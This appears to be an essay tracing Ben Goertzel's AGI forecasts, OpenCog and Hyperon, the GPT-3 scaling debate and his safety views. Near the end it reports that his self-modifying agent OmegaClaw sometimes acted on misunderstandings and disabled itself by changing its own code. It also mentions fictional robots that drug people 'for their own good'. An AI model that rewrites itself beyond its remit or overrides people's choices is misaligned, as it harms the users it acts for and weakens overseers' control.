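By 2013 Goertzel had moved to Hong Kong. He told Olson that he planned to connect OpenCog to a Robokind, a small humanoid robot designed by David Hanson, and produce a robot with roughly the intelligence of a toddler. He hoped this "Sputnik" demonstration would prompt heavy spending on AGI, as the Soviet satellite had prompted the United States to spend heavily on space. He thought adult-level intelligence would then take at most five more years.

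A funding proposal from that February, *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2013), is more specific. Goertzel asked the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, to support a robot that would score highly on the WPPSI, an IQ test for preschool children. Children taking the test answer questions in English, recognise visual patterns and handle blocks and puzzles. Goertzel stipulated that the robot should not be engineered or taught specifically for the test.

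He needed that condition because a machine might have been built to do the puzzles and nothing else. Children who do well at these puzzles tend to do well at other things, so a psychologist can infer a good deal from a child's score, but the same need not be true of a machine. In the proposal, even a high score achieved under that condition is only a first step towards a robot with the general abilities of a three-year-old.

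The robot was to see using a vision program called DeSTIN. OpenCog reasons mainly with symbols, such as a statement that the ball is on the table, while DeSTIN turns images into lists of numbers. The main new research was to join the two, so that the robot could recognise which numbers mean "ball". According to the timetable in *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, the team would begin connecting them between May and October 2013 and try the robot on the test's vocabulary section. By April 2014 the team would have finished the connection and be testing the robot on recognising real objects and answering common-sense questions about them. The schedule was ambitious, given that DeSTIN's developers were still publishing results on handwritten digits.

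### Money for the toddler

Goertzel already had a grant of about $342,000 from the Hong Kong government for a less ambitious version, to which companies had to add $38,000. The grant paid for six students and junior programmers for two years, at less than $30,000 per person per year including overheads. He asked Epstein for another $480,000 over the same period, mainly for an experienced AI researcher and a senior software engineer, whom he considered necessary to succeed on the test. He estimated that the extra money would double the team's productivity. Together, these sums come to about $430,000 a year, a seventh of what he had asked for in 2009.

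The Hong Kong grant was officially for toy robot software, not AGI. LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel* reproduces a description by Goertzel in which the grant's title refers to software that would let toy robots learn, communicate and bond emotionally with people. This fits Omohundro's remark that researchers work on what they can get paid for. A toy that seems to have a personality could be a product within a few years, and the programmers building it could work on OpenCog at the same time.

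Goertzel and David Hanson also turned to crowdfunding. In mid-2013 Hanson's company launched an Indiegogo campaign for a robot called Adam Z1, with help from the roboticist Mark Tilden and Gino Yu, who led the Hong Kong project. Streams reported in *Robot Adam Z1* that Hanson planned to spend a year and a half on a robot with the intelligence of a three-year-old. It would play with blocks, draw, talk, make suitable facial expressions, and make and carry out plans. Its software would be free for others to improve. In *To create a robot with common sense, mimic a toddler*, Keay (2013) pointed readers to the campaign, which was still running, and to a *New Scientist* opinion piece on Goertzel's ideas. Both reports appeared before the campaign closed, so neither gives a final total.

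Goertzel thought an AGI needs a basic understanding of the everyday human world. In remarks quoted in io9's *A project to build a robot*, he argued that the easiest way to provide it was to give the system something like a human body and let it learn from experience. This addresses a weakness of the virtual dog, which could look up the objects around it. But a body also made the project harder, because the team had to deal with cameras and motors before it could test much of the reasoning.

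### The 2025 forecast and Goertzel's yardsticks

Goertzel told Olson that his team had five employees and had coded about 40% of the OpenCog design. By comparison, IBM had put about 25 people on Watson, the question-answering program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Goertzel still expected human-level AI by 2025 unless funding failed.

That date was not absurd if we consider only the coding, since OpenCog had been going for about five years and at the same rate the team would finish the other 60% in about 2020. But the finished code might not work, and the hardest parts of a design are often left until last. The estimate of five years from toddler to adult is even more doubtful. A human toddler grows into an adult because its brain can already learn what an adult needs to know, but a robot might reach a toddler's level using methods that could take it no further.

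The date was about six years later than the one Goertzel gave in 2009 assuming generous funding, and the new forecast was harder to check. In 2009 he had also given odds for the case without generous funding, so readers could judge his forecast whether or not the money came. This time he gave one date, with an exception for insufficient funding, and didn't specify how little money would count as insufficient.

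He did, however, offer some yardsticks that did not depend on his own project. He thought that mastering the board game Go or proving hard theorems would mean more than Watson's victory. Watson mostly had to find answers that people had already written down. Go has too many possible continuations for a computer to work through them all, and in 2013 the best programs still needed a head start of several stones to beat a professional. To prove a hard theorem, a program may have to come up with intermediate steps that nobody has written down. Yet both are single tasks, and by Goertzel's own argument about narrow AI, a program that mastered one might be no use for anything else, so they are better tests of how difficult a problem AI can solve than of how general it is.

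Goertzel also warned that aiming directly at adult conversation led to dead ends. A programmer who wants a machine to chat like an adult can get quick results with stock phrases and changes of subject that don't help it understand anything. A toddler says much less, but usually talks about things it has seen and handled. The warning was reasonable for the chatbots of the time, though it depended on machines being unable to gain much understanding from text alone.

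He singled out DeepMind as promising among other people's projects. It was then a small London company whose founders, including Shane Legg, were combining deep learning with reinforcement learning, much as Arel had proposed in 2009.

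## 2015 to 2026: why the dates passed and what happened instead

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo passed one of the tests that Goertzel had proposed in 2013 when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined deep learning and reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves, and it could only play Go. OpenCog, which Goertzel meant to be general, had no comparable success.

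Olson had seldom pressed his interviewees, but when he interviewed Goertzel again in 2020, he confronted him with two missed dates. OpenCog's developers had drawn up a roadmap in 2011 that gave 2019 to 2021 for "Full-On Human Level AGI". A demonstration called "V2", planned for 2020, had moved to 2025.

Goertzel attributed the delay to a lack of money. Nobody had given OpenCog large-scale funding, and a donation drive in 2016 had failed. He estimated that $25 million would be enough. In 2009 he had wanted $3 million a year for about ten years, or about $30 million, so his estimate had changed little in eleven years. The remaining cost should have fallen if the earlier work had completed much of the design, or risen if it had exposed serious problems. The two effects may have cancelled out, but it seems more likely that the estimate was never closely based on the progress of the work.

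The date on the roadmap may also have been more of a target than a forecast. While living in Hong Kong, Goertzel told Lazarus in *Hong Kong artificial intelligence pioneer on immortality, the age of robots* that the singularity could come between 2025 and 2100. He has long expected it to follow human-level AI quickly, so a range extending to 2100 is hard to reconcile with a roadmap that ended in 2021.

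By 2026 Goertzel was blaming humanity's lack of effort as well as a lack of donors. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira reminded him of his 2007 talk about reaching AGI in ten years. Goertzel replied that the talk's title had included the words "If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity had not tried until OpenAI's ChatGPT startled the people who controlled the money.

This is roughly what his "Sputnik" theory predicted. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AGI Sputnik moment*, he and Joel Pitt also argued that a striking demonstration would start such rapid development that later attempts at regulation would be futile or dangerous, so researchers should work on safety beforehand. Both the demonstration and the money came, but most of the money went to companies building language models. Their progress supports his claim that serious funding speeds up AI, but it doesn't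 show whether $25 million would have made OpenCog work.

### One memory for many algorithms

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in one store, called the Atomspace, which several algorithms read and update. The Atomspace is a weighted hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, a link joins two points. A link in a hypergraph can join any number of points, so one link can record that Ann gave Bob a ball. In the Atomspace, a link can also join other links, so a second link can record that Carol saw this happen. The weights show how probable each statement is and how much evidence supports it.

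Suppose that a robot wants something that rolls and sees a covered basket. It knows of 100 objects, of which 20 are balls and 30 roll. It believes that 80% of the things in the basket are balls, and that 90% of balls roll. OpenCog's reasoning program can combine these beliefs using a rule for deduction:

*s<sub>AC</sub>* = *s<sub>AB</sub>* *s<sub>BC</sub>* + (1 − *s<sub>AB</sub>*) × (*s<sub>C</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>* *s<sub>BC</sub>*) / (1 − *s<sub>B</sub>*)

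Here A is the contents of the basket, B is balls and C is things that roll. *s<sub>AB</sub>* is the share of A that belongs to B, and *s<sub>B</sub>* is the share of all objects that are balls. The first term covers the balls in the basket and is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second covers everything else in the basket. Since 18 of the 20 balls roll, 12 of the other 80 objects must roll, or 15% of them, so this term is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The program adds the two terms and stores a new link that gives a thing from the basket a 75% chance of rolling.

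Other algorithms can use that link. One that chooses actions might send the robot to the basket. Another, which evolves small programs by varying them and keeping the best, might build the link into a procedure for finding toys. This is the "cognitive synergy" that Goertzel described in 2009. But the rule assumes that the balls in the basket are typical. If they are flat, 75% is far too high, and every algorithm that relies on the link will use a wrong estimate.

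Such a design runs badly on graphics chips, the hardware behind most recent progress in AI. These chips are fast because they do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, preferably numbers stored side by side. Neural networks suit them because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. A program working through the Atomspace has to follow links to scattered places in memory, and what it finds at one link determines where it goes next and which rule it applies. This leaves much of the chip idle. OpenCog therefore gained much less than neural networks did from the cheap computing power of the 2010s.

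Goertzel's remedy was OpenCog Hyperon, a successor that he described in UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI is the future* as a framework for neural, symbolic and evolutionary AI. It was meant to let the Atomspace grow across many machines. Its programming language, MeTTa, was designed to let a program change its own code, which the Novamente engine of 2009 could not do. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, a 2025 interview, Goertzel said that the chipmaker Nvidia had written the software libraries that let researchers scale up neural networks, and that nobody had done the same for other approaches. He had spent much of the previous three years trying to do this himself.

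### GPT-3 and the argument about scale

In 2020, the main rival to such designs was the language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI had just introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor. Goertzel told Olson that scaling up narrow methods could not yield AGI and that GPT-3 was "not on a path towards AGI". He gave his reasons at greater length in *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI* (Goertzel, 2020).

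His main complaint was that GPT-3 lacked symbol grounding, the ability to connect an abstract symbol with particular cases. It could write a correct line of code for reversing any list, but when a user gave it a list of eight numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order. People rarely make this mistake because they usually know what reversing a list means before they learn to program it. GPT-3 had learned to match English descriptions with code, apparently without learning what a list is. It also answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense, saying, for example, that a blade of grass has one eye.

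Goertzel's second argument was about arithmetic. GPT-3 was reliable with two-digit numbers and usually right with three-digit ones, but only about 20% right with four or five digits. Someone who knows how to add can add numbers of any length, apart from slips, and someone who doesn't will get nearly everything wrong, so a score of 20% fits neither case. GPT-3 also did better when large numbers had commas, which should make no difference to a system that has learned the procedure. Goertzel concluded that GPT-3 was interpolating between examples.

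He also thought scaling was inefficient. GPT models' scores on language tasks had risen in a roughly straight line while the number of parameters grew exponentially. If each tenfold increase in size adds five points to a score, for example, going from 60 to 80 takes a model 10,000 times as large.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) took the other side of the dispute in *Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that larger networks, given more data and computing power, keep acquiring more general abilities. Gwern drew attention to meta-learning, or learning to learn, in GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions without further training. He urged people to read samples of its writing because benchmark graphs didn't show the variety of things it could do. Goertzel had noticed the same ability and called it "really cool and amazing", but he thought GPT-3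 was manipulating patterns of words without understanding what the words meant.

Goertzel described GPT-3's weaknesses accurately, but he was too quick to treat them as permanent flaws in the method. A system that scores 20% on long sums might never learn to add, or it might be partway to learning. OpenAI and its competitors went on to train larger systems, which was the way to find out.

### What the larger models achieved

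The larger models passed most of the tests once proposed for AGI. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a Turing test in which judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges took it for the person 73% of the time. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, while the AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 who asked about the test were told it meant an hour-long conversation.

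Proving hard theorems, Goertzel's other test from 2013, provides stronger evidence. In 2024, DeepMind's programs AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the six. The problems are new each year and require full proofs, so a program has to find the intermediate steps itself, which is hard to describe as mere interpolation between examples.

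Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group that language models succeeded in mathematics contests because they were coupled with formal verifiers, programs that check each step of a proof. This was true of AlphaProof, but not of the gold-medal models of 2025, which wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Even when a system has a verifier, the verifier can only reject bad proofs, so another part of the system has to produce a good one.

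The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put GPT-3's at nine seconds. The tasks in its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that longer tasks were needed as models improved. By 21 February 2026, the best model METR had measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of fourteen and a half hours.

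These tasks mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be much less dependable than its time horizon implies. At an 80% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour. Still, Goertzel had written in 2020 that most jobs involving language were far beyond GPT-3, and GPT-3's successors were now doing parts of many of those jobs.

### Jobs, creativity and a new date

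Goertzel has accepted much of this. In the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, recorded in 2025, he estimated that language models with minor additions could take over about 95% of human jobs. He thought most work repeats something people have already done and recorded on the internet, but that the models lacked the creativity AGI needs.

He explained this with music. In his view, a neural network trained on all the music written before 1900 will never invent hip hop or progressive jazz. If asked to combine West African rhythm with Western classical music, it may set a Bach fugue to a West African beat, which is much less than the creators of jazz did. But this is a thought experiment, and he gave no results from such a network. It also sets a very high standard, since hardly any musicians invent a genre either.

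Shane Legg distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Goertzel's argument about music concerns full AGI, so a system could fail his test and still be minimal AGI.

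Goertzel defines AGI informally as the ability to generalise about as well as people do, including to things far from what one has been taught. He told Info-Tech Research Group that a machine trained separately for 95% of jobs might be extremely useful but still lack this ability. This objection is reasonable, and he made it to collections of narrow programs in 2009. But it is harder to apply to a single model that does all these jobs and can learn another from a few examples.

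Goertzel has a better case on learning. Companies freeze a language model's parameters after training, so it does not keep learning from its work as a person does. If they kept training it on new material, it would tend to lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers get around this by giving models external notes to consult. Goertzel thinks AGI needs a network that can keep changing, and his team is trying to scale up predictive coding, a training method in which each artificial neuron can adjust itself separately. The usual method, backpropagation, generally adjusts the whole network together. When he spoke to Info-Tech, he was again relying on a promising method that no one had made work at the very large scale he needed.

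His dates have been steadier lately. In early 2024, he told Koetsier in *AGI in 3 to 8 years* that AGI would arrive within that range, which means 2027 to 2032. In 2025 he gave 2029, plus or minus two or three years, and in 2026 he told Shapira 2029 again, though perhaps 2027 or 2032. He had also told Olson in 2009 that, without extra funding, there was a 70% chance of AGI by 2029.

In 2009 and 2013, Goertzel was mainly forecasting the success of his own design, OpenCog. He now adopts the date that Ray Kurzweil derived from trends in computing power, and says it would hold whether AGI came from larger language models or from a mixture of methods. This makes the forecast more believable, but AGI arriving in 2029 would be little evidence of whether OpenCog was a good idea.

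According to The Decoder, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later.

### Where the projects stand

By 2026, Goertzel said that Hyperon's infrastructure basically worked, and his team was moving two decades of prototypes onto it. The most striking result so far came from a side project called OmegaClaw. It was inspired by OpenClaw, which lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer by repeatedly choosing an action and checking the result. OmegaClaw adds an Atomspace to record what the system has done and why, and is written in about two hundred lines of MeTTa. When a user suggests an improvement to its memory or reasoning, OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code while the conversation continues.

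Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw was the first practical system in his AGI career to show far more capability than he thought he was putting in. He admitted that the improvement did not necessarily show up on benchmarks, so the evidence is mostly his impression of using it. He also said OmegaClaw was "piggybacking" on language models. In 2020, he had conceded that GPT-3 might be a useful resource for an AGI system, and its successors now supply many of OmegaClaw's abilities.

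Voss is still pursuing AGI through Aigo, which sells conversational software and develops a cognitive architecture. The public record of Rohrer's BECCA ends in 2018.

Arel had told Olson that adult-level AGI was possible by 2019. That year, McDonald's bought Apprente, a speech-recognition company he had co-founded, whose software took orders at drive-throughs. Goertzel, who used the software and is friends with Apprente's founders, told the Future of Life Institute that it worked but that McDonald's withdrew it for organisational reasons. He gave this as an example of how slowly companies adopt AI that can already do a job. Arel later founded another voice-AI company, Tenyx, which Salesforce agreed to buy in 2024.

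### The dangerous years

In later interviews, Goertzel said he expects a human-level AGI to become far more than human within six to twelve months, mainly by rewriting its own software, and regards that period as the most dangerous. He worries less about a kind machine turning on people than about a government or company using an early AGI to dominate everyone else. He also told Info-Tech Research Group that AGI might take people's jobs before it could make goods abundant. He thought rich countries would probably pay a basic income, but many African governments could not.

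Goertzel doubts that fixed rules would keep an AGI safe. He gave the Future of Life Institute the example of Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots ordered to protect people from harm forbid them to use power tools and drug them when they are unhappy. He would rather raise an AGI somewhat like a child, by working with it on useful things. He would also give it the goal of changing its other goals slowly and in close contact with human values as those values change.

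Shapira pressed Goertzel on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. Goertzel called it dishonest and misleading, but accepted that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals was probably possible. He thought the important question was which machines people would actually build. This is a fair point, but a good outcome then depends entirely on the builders' ability to make a machine compassionate and keep it that way.

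He believes he has shown mathematically that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably remain compassionate as it modified itself, partly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He has not managed to prove this for the period he fears most, when a machine is barely at human level and less able to predict what a change will do. He has also failed to convince himself that a superintelligence that started out nasty would become kind.

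Goertzel has seen a small example of the difficulty in OmegaClaw. It sometimes misunderstood its user and did the wrong thing, and it occasionally disabled itself by changing its own code. The team now has it copy itself and test each change on the copy. Goertzel also liked Omohundro's proposal to rebuild the world's software so that its safety can be proved mathematically, but he was not convinced that this would rule out a rogue AGI.

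Goertzel refused to seriously estimate the probability of catastrophe, and said "π percent" when Shapira insisted on a number. Shapira then asked whether he would halve the time every research group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said yes, because he thought he would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway, though his missed dates are a reason to doubt that.
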